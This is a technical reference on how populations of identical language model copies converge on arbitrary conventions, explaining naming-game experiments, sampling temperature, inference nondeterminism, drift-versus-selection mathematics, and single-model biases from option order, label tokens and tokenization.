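# How small biases and chance decide what groups of identical AI models agree on

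## Identical models and how a group of them settles on one option

Many systems of AI agents run several copies of one language model at once. The copies share weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any text. They differ only in their prompts, the record of what has happened to them so far, and the random draws behind each answer. Groups of these copies can all settle on the same option even when the alternatives are practically interchangeable. The outcome sometimes depends on chance and sometimes on a bias that can be too small to detect by testing a single copy.

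Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 model play a game with two meaningless letters, Q and M. At each step a program picked two copies at random, and each named a letter without seeing the other's answer. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Copies that had not yet played chose almost evenly between the letters, naming M in 5,079 of 10,000 first choices. Yet in all 40 runs, the group came to agree on M.

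A fair coin would give a count at least that far from 5,000 in about 12% of attempts, so the first choices give no good reason to suspect a preference. But all 40 groups settled on M. If each had settled on a letter by the equivalent of a coin toss, the chance of all 40 settling on the same one would be about 1 in 550 billion. Something therefore favoured M, though it hardly showed in the first choices.

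### From text to a choice

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters, and a program called the tokenizer splits the input into them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model then generates text. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one. The software running the model then lays the probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that interval, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. It adds this token to the text and repeats the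 process.

Temperature (T) controls how much chance affects which token is picked. The program divides every score by T before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the top-scoring token has a probability of 0.87 at T = 0.5, 0.64 at T = 1 and 0.45 at T = 2. Dividing by zero is impossible, so at T = 0 most software picks the top-scoring token every time.

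With only two candidates, the probability of the first depends on a single quantity, the gap d between its score and its rival's:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose M leads Q by 0.016. At temperature T = 0.5, the setting in the Q-and-M experiment, the model picks M 50.8% of the time. It picks M 54% of the time at T = 0.1 and 83% at T = 0.01, and it always picks M at T = 0. Whether a model is near-even therefore depends on the temperature, and a test result at one temperature does not carry over to another.

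### Why identical copies answer differently

All copies of a model would give the same answer if they received the same prompt and the same stream of pseudo-random numbers, and if the hardware did the arithmetic in the same way each time. In ordinary use, each call uses new random numbers, and the prompts differ too. In the Q-and-M game, the program shuffled the order of the two letters for each agent at every interaction, so that a habit of picking the first item would not favour either letter overall. The prompt also includes a record of recent rounds, and these records soon diverge, since one copy may have met three partners who played M while another has met none. Agents with tools vary further, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, because a web page or a database can return something new from one call to the next.

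Arithmetic is a less visible source of variation. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round as they go, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control, so the result looks random to the user.

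In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero, where every answer should be the same, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving software SGLang adopted the same approach.

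This noise affects near-even choices most. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying requests and tracked token probabilities instead of text. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. Softmax explains the pattern. With two options at T = 1, a small shift in the gap between their scores changes one option's probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift, and p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests, whereas *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found less as they grew from 8 to 32.

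For agents that sample at temperature 0.5, noise of this kind probably matters little. A copy whose probability of M varies between 0.50 and 0.51 still chooses M about half the time. This assumes that the noise doesn't consistently favor one option; Fu and colleagues measured its size but not its direction. But at temperature zero, a rounding difference can decide the answer when two options are nearly tied.

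### The naming game

The Q-and-M experiment is a version of the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without central control. In the form that Flint Ashery and colleagues gave it, the game runs as follows:

1. A population of N agents starts with empty memories and a common pool of W allowed names.
2. The program picks two agents at random and shows each one the rules, the pool and its own memory.
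3. Each agent outputs one name. Both gain points if the names match, and both lose points if they differ.
4. Each agent's memory gains a line with the two names and the payoff, and drops its oldest line once it holds more than H rounds.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until nearly all recent interactions succeed or the run reaches a time limit.

In the Q-and-M case, N was 24, W was 2 and H was 5. Researchers usually count time in population rounds of N pairwise interactions, so each agent plays twice per round on average. The prompt does not mention a group, and no reward depends on group-wide agreement. Each agent has a reason only to match its next partner, and it can base its choice only on what earlier partners played.

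Other versions change the details. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, describe a minimal game for simple simulated agents, each with an inventory of words. A speaker says a word from its inventory. If the hearer already has that word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the hearer is a language model that answers yes or no to the proposed word. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, drops the points and lets only the hearer record the exchange.

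All these versions have a feedback loop in which one agent's output becomes another agent's evidence. If two copies happen to match on M, both become more likely to play M next, and when they do, their next partners have an M in memory. Tanaka calls this mutual in-context learning, where in-context learning means that a model adapts to material in its prompt without any change to its weights.

### Symmetry, chance and hidden bias

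Two options, M and Q, are symmetric for a model if swapping their names changes no probability. An agent with an empty memory must therefore play each with probability one half. For an agent with a history, the probability of playing M after a given history must equal the probability of playing Q after the same history with every M and Q swapped.

The number of such conditions grows quickly with memory length. An agent's memory state is the record included in its prompt. The formula in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,365 possible memory states for two names and a memory of up to five rounds. The empty state is its own mirror image, and the other 1,364 form 682 mirror pairs. Full symmetry therefore imposes 683 conditions, and a test of first choices checks only one of them. Llama 3.1 comes close to meeting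 that condition for Q and M but clearly breaks some of the others.

A group could still agree under perfect symmetry. In the minimal naming game with two words and a very large population, Castellano and colleagues show that an exact tie is unstable and that, without random fluctuations, whichever word has more users at the start takes over, however small its lead. In a finite group that starts tied, random pairings and random draws give one word the lead. This is symmetry breaking, in which each run ends on one option even though the rules favour neither. The symmetry remains across many runs, where each option should win about half the time.

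Tanaka borrows two terms from population genetics to describe how one option wins. Drift is change from random sampling alone, and selection is change from a systematic bias. Both can operate in a single group. In Tanaka's experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, agents named an object either Dog or Cat. Among 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, and among 800 it was consistently Cat. The model was the same in both cases, so a bias too weak to determine the winner in a small group was enough to determine it in a large one.

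A single run is not enough to tell whether chance or a hidden bias decided the outcome. Suppose a group ends on M. If chance alone decided, the probability of that result was one half. If a hidden bias decided, but nobody knew beforehand which letter it favoured, the probability of M was also one half. Seeing M therefore makes neither explanation more likely than it was before. A unanimous group looks equally convincing in both cases, and neither the speed nor the firmness of its agreement shows which explanation is correct.

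Repeated runs can distinguish chance from bias, provided that each run starts afresh with new random draws. Under pure chance, ten groups in a row agree on the same letter once in 512 attempts. Under a strong bias, they do so nearly every time. Less extreme results are harder to interpret. When Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the letters F and J to groups of Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 3.1, F won 24 of 40 runs. They count this as a group bias, but a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so the result fits either a modest bias towards F or no bias. Even a very lopsided result shows only that a bias exists, not whether it comes from the first choice, the responses to memory or the wording of the prompt.

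### Measuring one model and measuring a group

In a probe, researchers ask one model, in isolation, to choose between the options, usually many times. If the model's memory is empty, the probe can estimate its individual bias, which is its preference before any interaction. Studies use different criteria for calling a model unbiased. Flint Ashery and colleagues count actual choices and test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced them, so their result depends partly on how many choices they collect. Flint and colleagues get the probabilities directly from the model's scores. They treat a model as unbiased if its Jensen–Shannon distance from an even split, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is below 0.005. With two options, this means each probability must be within less than one percentage point of 50%.

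Collective bias is how much more often, across runs, the group settles on one option than on an equivalent one. The option that wins more often is called the strong option, and the other is the weak option. In the Q-and-M case, the individual bias is at most a percentage point or two, but the collective bias is as large as it can be.

Probes can also track a group while it plays. Tanaka polls the agents at intervals and does not add their answers to any agent's memory, so the polling does not affect the game.

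### What the agents see of one another

How well a probe predicts a group's behaviour depends on what the agents learn about each other. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs, and each sees only its own recent encounters. Two copies of the model can therefore have quite different evidence at the same time, so predicting the group's behaviour requires knowing how the model responds to every memory state that comes up in play.

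In other experiments, agents see running totals of others' choices. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent sees only how many of its contacts have shared a post, and has no memory. Its behavior can therefore be fully described by a single curve showing the probability of sharing at each count. Totals can also cover the entire population. Flint and colleagues consider that a different kind of system from theirs, and cite earlier work in which groups given population-wide totals failed to reach order above a certain size.

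Agents may also choose without contact, in which case any agreement has to come from their shared weights and prompts. If each of 24 copies independently picks M with probability 0.508, all 24 pick the same letter about once in eight million attempts. Even at a probability of 0.97, they are unanimous slightly less than half the time. As long as the temperature leaves the draws random, a slight preference in isolated copies produces a slightly uneven split and almost never a consensus. A probe with the same prompts and temperature is enough to predict the split in this setting.

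## Theory: when chance decides and when a small bias decides

Once copies respond to one another, each option's chance of winning depends on how strongly they respond and on whether a bias affects only their first choices or every choice. Physicists and geneticists worked out the mathematics of both questions long before language models existed.

### Copying without a bias

In the voter model, a program repeatedly picks an agent at random, and that agent adopts the option of another randomly picked agent. Castellano and colleagues trace the model to Clifford and Sudbury, who used it in 1973 to describe competing species. Holley and Liggett gave it its present name in 1975. The Moran model, from 1958, describes genes in a population of fixed size, where one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces another. If any agent can meet any other and neither option has an advantage, the two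 models give the same odds.

Suppose 51 of 100 agents choose M and 49 choose Q. The number choosing M rises by one when a Q agent copies an M agent, and falls by one when an M agent copies a Q agent. Both events require one agent from each group, so they are equally likely whatever the split. The number therefore drifts up and down at random in any single run, but its average over many runs stays at 51. The drift stops only when all 100 agents choose M or none do. For the average to remain 51, 51% of the runs must end with all 100 agents choosing M.

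By the same argument, if each agent makes its first choice independently and picks M with probability 0.51, M wins 51% of the time, whether the group has 8 agents or 10,000. Probing one isolated copy would then predict the group's odds exactly.

Copying takes a long time to bring a large group to agreement. A formula that Castellano and colleagues give for the voter model implies that N agents who start evenly split take an average of N × ln 2, or about 0.69N, population rounds to agree. That is about 17 rounds for 24 agents and 6,900 for 10,000.

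### Quantized Simplex Gossip

A language model that hears one word need not adopt it outright. Tanaka's model, Quantized Simplex Gossip, gives each agent a probability for every one of K labels. "Simplex" is the mathematical term for the set of all such distributions, and "quantized" means that agents send whole words and not the probabilities behind them. One interaction runs as follows:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
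2. The speaker draws m labels from its distribution and sends them.
3. The listener moves a fraction α of the way from its own distribution x towards the message y, so its new distribution is (1 − α)x + αy. The speaker does not change.

Here y is the share of each label in the message. The adaptation rate α lies between 0 and 1, and m measures how much a message conveys. With α = 1 and m = 1, a listener discards its old distribution and keeps only the word it just heard. Once every agent has listened at least once, the process is the voter model.

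The symmetry breaks because agents send single words instead of their full distributions. Suppose there are two labels, M and Q, every agent is at 50/50, and α = 0.2. If speakers sent their full distributions, listeners would receive 50/50 and the group would never leave the even split. But if a speaker sends the word M, the listener moves to 60/40 in favor of M and becomes more likely to send M on its own turn. Q was equally likely, so M gains nothing on average, but either word moves the group off the even split. Agents that start with different distributions and exchange them in full do come to agree, but on a shared mixture such as 60/40 rather than on one word.

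Tanaka follows this process with a quantity U, the sum of the squares of the population's average probabilities. U is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the average distribution match, so it runs from 1/K at an even split to 1 at full agreement. Starting from an even split, one interaction raises U on average by

α² / (mN²) × (1 − 1/K)

The listener moves by α times its distance from the message, and since it is one of N agents, the population average moves by α/N times that distance. Moves towards different labels cancel on average, but U depends on squared distances, which do not cancel, so the formula contains α²/N². The factor 1 − 1/K is the squared distance from an even distribution to a single label, and averaging m draws divides the variance of the message by m.

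With 24 agents, two labels and α = m = 1, the first interaction raises U by about 0.0009. U grows more slowly as agents become more certain, because their words vary less. If all agents stay roughly alike, agreement takes on the order of mN²/α² interactions, or mN/α² population rounds, so lowering α from 1 to 0.2 makes it take about 25 times longer. Tanaka's proof that the group must eventually agree covers only α = 1. Simulated groups with smaller α also settle on a winner, but there is no proof that they always do.

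### A bias in every message

Tanaka adds a bias by tilting what speakers say. If a speaker's internal probability of M is p, the odds of M are p/(1 − p), and the tilt multiplies them by e^h. Equivalently, it adds h to their logarithm, the log-odds. The speaker then says M with probability

p·e^h / (p·e^h + 1 − p)

A tilt of h = 0.04 turns 50/50 into 51/49. Unlike a bias in first choices, it acts every time an agent speaks.

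Selection and drift now compete over the population's average probability of M, also written p for a group of similar agents. In each interaction, the tilt raises p by (α/N) × h × p(1 − p) on average. Sampling moves p up or down at random with variance (α²/(mN²)) × p(1 − p). For a process made of many small random steps, the chance of reaching 1 before 0 depends on the ratio of twice the average step to the variance. The factor p(1 − p) appears in both and cancels, which leaves the same ratio at every value of p:

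2mNh/α = 2Γ, where Γ = mNh/α

From a starting value p₀, a process with a constant ratio reaches 1 first with probability

(1 − e^(−2Γp₀)) / (1 − e^(−2Γ))

At p₀ = 1/2 the numerator is 1 − e^(−Γ), and the denominator factors into (1 − e^(−Γ))(1 + e^(−Γ)). Cancelling gives

P(M wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

When Γ is close to zero, M wins about half the runs. When Γ is large, M nearly always wins. Tanaka puts the crossover where Γ = 1, at a group size of

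N_c = α / (m|h|)

At the crossover size, the favoured option wins 73% of the time, and at four times that size it wins 98%. For a 51/49 tilt with α = m = 1, the crossover size is 25 agents.

The bias is more likely to decide the outcome when groups are larger or messages are longer, because both average out the chance variation in individual draws while the bias keeps favouring the same option. Faster learning has the opposite effect, because a higher α increases the effect of the bias in proportion to α but the variance in proportion to α². A group that learns faster is therefore more likely to agree on the option that the bias disfavours.

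The derivation requires α to be small. If an agent is certain of Q, its odds of M are zero, and multiplying them by e^h leaves them at zero. At α = 1, every agent becomes certain the first time it listens, and from then on the tilt has no effect. For m = 1, accounting for the spread in the agents' probabilities changes the exponent from Nh/α to Nh(1 − α)/α. The correction is this reference's own calculation. The two exponents nearly agree when α is small, and at α = 1/2 the corrected one equals Nh.

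A tilt can also affect agents that are certain if it makes some of them more likely to be copied, as a fitness advantage does in the Moran model. If an M agent is e^h times as likely to be copied as a Q agent, M wins from an even split with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Nh/2)). The crossover size is then twice as large but still proportional to 1/h.

### When a lead feeds itself

So far, apart from the tilt, an agent's probability of saying M has equaled its belief in M. Tanaka examines a version in which the speaker raises each of its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. When T is below 1, speakers exaggerate their beliefs. At T = 0.5, for example, an agent with a 60% belief in M says M 69% of the time. Near an even split, this exaggeration makes any lead grow on average at a rate of α(1/T − 1) per round. When T is above 1, speakers understate their beliefs and a lead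 shrinks.

The two-word naming game also has leads that grow. In the minimal version, each agent knows only M, only Q, or both. Writing a, b and c for the shares of these three groups, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, give the average behaviour of a large population as

da/dt = −ab + c² + ac

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc

with one unit of time equal to one population round. The term −ab covers agents that knew one word and have now heard the other. The term c² covers pairs of undecided agents that succeed with a word and drop its rival, and the last term covers the net flow of undecided agents into a camp when they meet its members. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

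d(a − b)/dt = c(a − b)

The lead grows at a proportional rate equal to c, the share of undecided agents. If the camps are exactly equal, the population settles at a = b ≈ 0.382 and c = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.236. (Baronchelli and colleagues give about 0.18 for a and b, but with their ratio of a to c the shares would not add up to one.) Near this point, a lead grows at a rate of 0.236 per round and doubles about every three rounds, so a tie between the words is unstable.

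How fast a word's lead grows depends on how agents react to a success. Castelló, Baronchelli and Loreto (2009), in *Consensus and ordering in language dynamics*, study a version in which agents drop the other word after a success only with probability β. The lead then grows at rate c(3β − 1)/2. One word takes over if β is above 1/3. If β is below 1/3, leads shrink and the population stays split between the two words.

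In the standard game, where β = 1, self-reinforcement makes groups agree quickly. Foxall (2017) proves in *The Naming Game on the complete graph* that once only two words remain, a large group of N agents needs at most about 3.1 × ln N rounds to agree, even from the least favourable start. For 10,000 agents, that is about 29 rounds, compared with roughly 6,900 under copying.

Because the group commits early, a bias in first choices can matter much more than it does under copying. Let each of N agents independently pick M first with probability 1/2 + e. The number who pick M averages N/2 + Ne, with a standard deviation of about √N/2, so the average lies 2e√N standard deviations above a tie. If whichever word leads after the first choices always wins, then

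P(M wins) ≈ Φ(2e√N)

where Φ(x) is the normal distribution function, the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean.

The same expression appears in a related model where the randomness comes from which agents meet, rather than from their first choices. In *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, Krapivsky and Redner let random groups of three agents all adopt their group's majority option. They solve the model exactly and find that, in large populations, an option with a starting share of 1/2 + e wins with probability close to Φ(2e√N). *Effect of higher-order interactions on noisy majority-rule dynamics with random group sizes* (2026) shows why a bell curve appears. Near an even split, the average step is proportional to the lead while the variance hardly changes, so the general formula for the winning probability becomes an integral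 over a bell curve. Under copying with a constant tilt, the same formula gives the 1/(1 + e^(−Γ)) curve, because the ratio of the average step to the variance stays constant.

For the naming game, Φ(2e√N) is somewhat too high, because chance can still overturn a small first-choice lead in the opening rounds. Including this later noise, at the transition rates Foxall lists, lowers the estimate to about Φ(1.15e√N), again by this reference's own calculation. The group must therefore be about three times as large for a given first-choice bias to be equally decisive. Simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues agree with the general pattern. When they merged two populations that had each settled on a different word, the smaller one's word sometimes won, but less often as the total population grew.

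### One 51/49 bias in three settings

The table, also calculated for this reference, gives the probability that the favoured option wins when the bias is 51/49. The middle column uses Tanaka's formula with α = m = 1 and h = ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.040. The last column uses Φ(2e√N) with e = 0.01.

| Agents | Copying, bias in first choices only | Copying, tilt in every message | Self-reinforcing, bias in first choices only |
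|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 800 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In all three settings, an isolated copy with no history would choose the favoured option 51% of the time, which takes thousands of trials to distinguish from 50%. But in a group of 800, that option might win half the time, about 70% of the time or almost always, depending on the setting.

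A persistent bias outweighs chance in much smaller groups than a bias in first choices does, because it affects many choices during the long random drift that copying produces. The group size needed is proportional to 1/h, so halving the bias doubles it. For a bias in first choices under self-reinforcement, the size needed is proportional to 1/e², so halving the bias quadruples it, and the average lead reaches one standard deviation only at 2,500 agents.

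The exact figures depend on details of the models. Tanaka's formula does not strictly hold at α = 1, so the middle column is better read as the corrected result for α = 1/2, which gives the same numbers. The Moran version of the tilt gives 0.54, 0.62 and 0.88 for the first three sizes and very close to 1 for the larger sizes. In the last column, the correction for later noise lowers 0.71 to 0.63 and 0.98 to 0.87.

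In the Q-and-M experiment, M won all 40 runs with 24 agents. On its own, the 50.8 to 49.2 preference in first choices would give M only a 51% chance of winning a run under copying and 53% under self-reinforcement, so 40 straight wins would be practically impossible. A bias of the same size in every message could produce this result, but only if the copies learned slowly. In Tanaka's formula, α would have to be below about 0.3 for even a 5% chance of 40 straight wins. Otherwise the bias must lie in how the copies respond to what they remember.

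### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the theory of drift with groups of 2 to 32 copies of GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each interaction, the agents chose a name for an object from three made-up five-letter labels, such as "hdsad" and "vokhg", which the program listed in a shuffled order. Each agent saw the last ten labels it had received from partners. Tanaka ran each model five times at each group size, with 30 interactions per agent in each run, so a run with 32 agents had 960 interactions.

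The results matched the theory in three respects. For each model, a single fitted value of α reproduced the growth of U across all group sizes. The early growth in U per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed to reach U = 0.9 rose roughly as N². Tanaka also ran groups of four GPT-4o agents with ten labels and messages of one to four labels, with ten runs for each message length. Early growth fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of labels per message.

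The time to agreement is a better test of which learning rule the models follow than the 1/N² law. At an even split, that law holds for almost any rule in which one agent updates at a time, because that agent can move the average by only 1/N of its own change. The predicted times to agreement differ more. Between 8 and 32 agents, copying predicts a 16-fold increase in the number of interactions, whereas the two-word naming game's N × ln N law predicts an increase of less than sevenfold. The observed near-quadratic growth therefore suggests that in this setup the models behave more like copiers than like players of the minimal naming game.

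The evidence is thin, with only five runs per point and only small groups. Tanaka's average times to agreement also leave out runs that ended below the threshold, which could make agreement in larger groups look faster than it is. If so, the true growth is steeper and further from the N × ln N law. The estimate of U can also be too high in the smallest groups, because Tanaka used only one answer per agent per round. With two agents and three labels, it averages 0.67 when both agents are completely undecided, although the true value is 0.33. Tanaka therefore treats the estimate as a proxy and relies on trends across group sizes.

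All these runs used labels chosen to be neutral, so they test drift and not the effect of a bias. Tanaka's evidence for the effect of a bias is the Dog-or-Cat experiment, in which Cat's chance of winning rose with group size. Cat won only some of the runs with 8 agents but every run with 800. The formula for a persistent tilt fits this pattern for h/α between about 0.005 and 0.2, a 40-fold range, so the experiment barely constrains the strength of the bias.

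Self-reinforcement could also explain the results. If 54% of GPT-4o's first choices were Cat, or 57% after the correction for later noise, Cat would win about 59% of runs with 8 agents and 99% with 800. The experiment therefore does not show whether the bias acts on every message or only at the start. Measuring the first choices of isolated copies and the time to agreement at several group sizes would help distinguish the two explanations.

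### Where the assumptions may fail

The formulas assume random mixing, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other, but some results hold more widely. Castellano and colleagues report that in the voter model, an option's chance of winning equals its starting share on regular grids of any dimension. On networks where some agents have many more contacts than others, that chance can depend on which agents hold the option and on whether the program first picks the agent that copies or the agent it copies.

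Tanaka's model also assumes one-step learning, in which each message moves the listener a fixed fraction of the way toward that message. But a language model rereads a window of recent messages and can respond to the pattern as a whole. After seeing M in seven of its last ten messages, it might say M 70% of the time, which resembles copying, or 95% of the time, which would be self-reinforcing. A single α cannot describe both responses, but a table of the language model's measured choice probabilities for every memory state can.

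The tilt, finally, is constant. It adds the same h to the log-odds whatever an agent has heard, whereas naming experiments have found biases that change with the content of memory. A constant tilt is nevertheless a useful first approximation, and it is possible to estimate one from a group's behaviour. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a square grid, each in a state of "yes" or "no". At each step a program showed one agent the states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili then fitted the log-odds of "yes" as

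2(h + Jk)

where k is the number of neighbours at "yes" minus the number at "no". In this formula, h measures a fixed preference for "yes" and J measures how strongly agents follow their neighbours.

The preference outweighed the influence of neighbours in all three small open models that De Nobili tested. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at the lowest temperature, the preference h was about 2.8 and the neighbours' influence J about 0.35. With these values, "yes" has a probability of about 94% even when all four neighbours are at "no". The preference alone gives "yes" log-odds of 2h, or 5.6, which is 140 times the 0.04 of a 51/49 split, so such a group would favour "yes" at any size. However, "yes" and "no" have strong associations, and arbitrary labels such as Q and M may not produce a similar preference.

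Temperature affected the models differently. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the fitted preference h fell from about 2.7 to nearly zero as the temperature rose to 0.3, and the agents hardly followed their neighbours at any temperature. Groups of Mistral 7B agents still reached nearly complete agreement at a temperature of 3.2.

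## Measurements on single models: order, labels, tokenizers and random choices

The formulas for groups use the size of the bias as an input. In real models, that bias can come from the order of the options, from labels such as A and B, or from the tokenizer splitting one option's name into more pieces than another's. Models are also poor at choosing randomly, even when the prompt asks them to. Researchers isolate each source by changing one feature and holding the others fixed. This is hardest for order and labels, because the second option in an ordinary labeled list is also option B.

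### Option order and label tokens

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice exams. Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 53% of questions correctly with the options in their original order, 68% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41% when every correct answer was moved to D. The questions were the same each time, so the model must have favoured some options regardless of their content.

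To find out whether the models favored certain letters or certain positions, Zheng and colleagues ran two variations. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a broad exam called MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary lists, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that label-token bias was the main cause and that position bias was smaller and irregular.

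Other models in their study fit this conclusion less well. Without letters, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was less biased, but still clearly biased, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on two of the three exams. An increase could happen if the effects of the letters and the places had partly cancelled each other. Removing the letters also meant that, for the open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts instead of single letters, which could itself affect the bias.

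In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the shuffling test on 11 models. The change in bias varied so much across models that they judged the test inconclusive. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The bias persisted and changed unpredictably, and they could not determine how much of it came from each source.

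The results also show that a finding about one model may not hold for its close relatives. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 66% when the correct answer was always A and 30% when it was always B. The chat version, which Meta made by training the same model further, scored 31% and 69%, respectively.

Models can strongly favor options near the start of a long list. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models up to 160 numbered options, with the correct one equally likely to be anywhere in the list. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, an even spread would put 20% of answers in the first fifth of the list. Llama 3.1 8B took 81% of its answers from there, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3 30B 46%.

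A preference for low numbers could have produced the same pattern. Lin and colleagues therefore reversed the numbering, so that the first option had the highest number, and the models still favoured the start of the list. They also kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the correct one at different points. The later the correct option came, the less often a model switched to it from the wrong option it had preferred before. For GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model, they measured only accuracy, which fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160, so their results don't show whether it also favours early options.

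The 2023 and 2026 studies may be compatible, because letters may matter more in a list of four lettered options and position may matter more in a list of 160 numbered ones. Neither study shows which bias is stronger in general.

### From exam questions to equal options

Exam questions have a correct answer, so a model's choice depends on what it has learned as well as on its bias. Zheng and colleagues propose a method for removing the bias that assumes an answer's probability is proportional to its probability based on content alone, multiplied by a fixed preference for its label. This preference multiplies the odds, as the tilt does in Tanaka's model.

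Suppose a model choosing between two equally good options, A and B, picks A 55% of the time. On a question where it is 95% sure that A is correct, the same bias raises its probability of answering A only to 96%. A bias that hardly affects exam scores can therefore matter a great deal in a naming game, where the options are equally good.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) tested something closer to such a game. They gave models 11 pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon", and asked them to pick each word with a probability of 50%. They marked one word in each pair and presented the pair in both orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the marked word 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second, a 13-point effect of position. Alibaba's Qwen 3 favoured the first word much more strongly, and only its preference for "day" was strong enough to overcome this.

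Shuffling the order, as in the Q-and-M game, evens out a position bias but can also hide a preference for a name. Suppose that being listed first adds s to a name's log-odds, being listed second subtracts s, and a preference for M adds w. If each order comes up half the time, the model picks M with probability

P(M) = ½ [σ(w + s) + σ(w − s)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Without a position bias, a preference of w = 0.2 gives M 55% of the choices. If the model also picks the first name 95% of the time when the names are otherwise equal, s is about 2.94 and M's share falls to 51%. The preference is as strong as before, but the position of the names now decides most choices. A model that always picked the first name would choose M exactly half the time.

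M's 50.8% share of first choices in the Q-and-M game therefore does not show that the copies were indifferent on any single prompt. If they tended to pick whichever letter was listed first, and this habit weakened once they had a history to respond to, a preference for M could appear during play without showing in the first choices. Counting the first choices separately for each order of the letters would test this explanation.

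### Tokenizers

A tokenizer keeps common strings whole and splits rarer ones. A one-token string gets its probability in one step, while the probability of a split string is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. In a perfectly trained model, "he" followed by "llo" would be exactly as likely as "hello". But in an untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, a one-token string is 32,000 times as likely as a two-token string.

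Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much of this difference remains after training. A direct comparison of whole and split strings would be misleading, because tokenizers keep the more common strings whole, and models predict common strings better anyway. The researchers got around this by using the way tokenizers build their vocabularies:

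1. Byte-pair encoding, a standard method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token.
2. It stops at a size that the designers chose beforehand, such as 32,000. If it runs on past that point, it produces a ranked list of the strings that just missed inclusion.
3. Strings just before and just after the cutoff are about equally common, but only those before it are single tokens.
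4. A sudden jump in the model's log-probabilities at the cutoff therefore measures the effect of being a single token.

This is called a regression discontinuity design, and economists use it to study rules with a sharp threshold. Lesci and colleagues applied it to a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. They trained their own models because developers rarely publish which strings just missed the cutoff.

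In a model with 57 million parameters, strings that were single tokens had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if the tokenizer had split them. The gap of 2.88 makes a string more than 17 times as likely when it is a single token. In the largest model, with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

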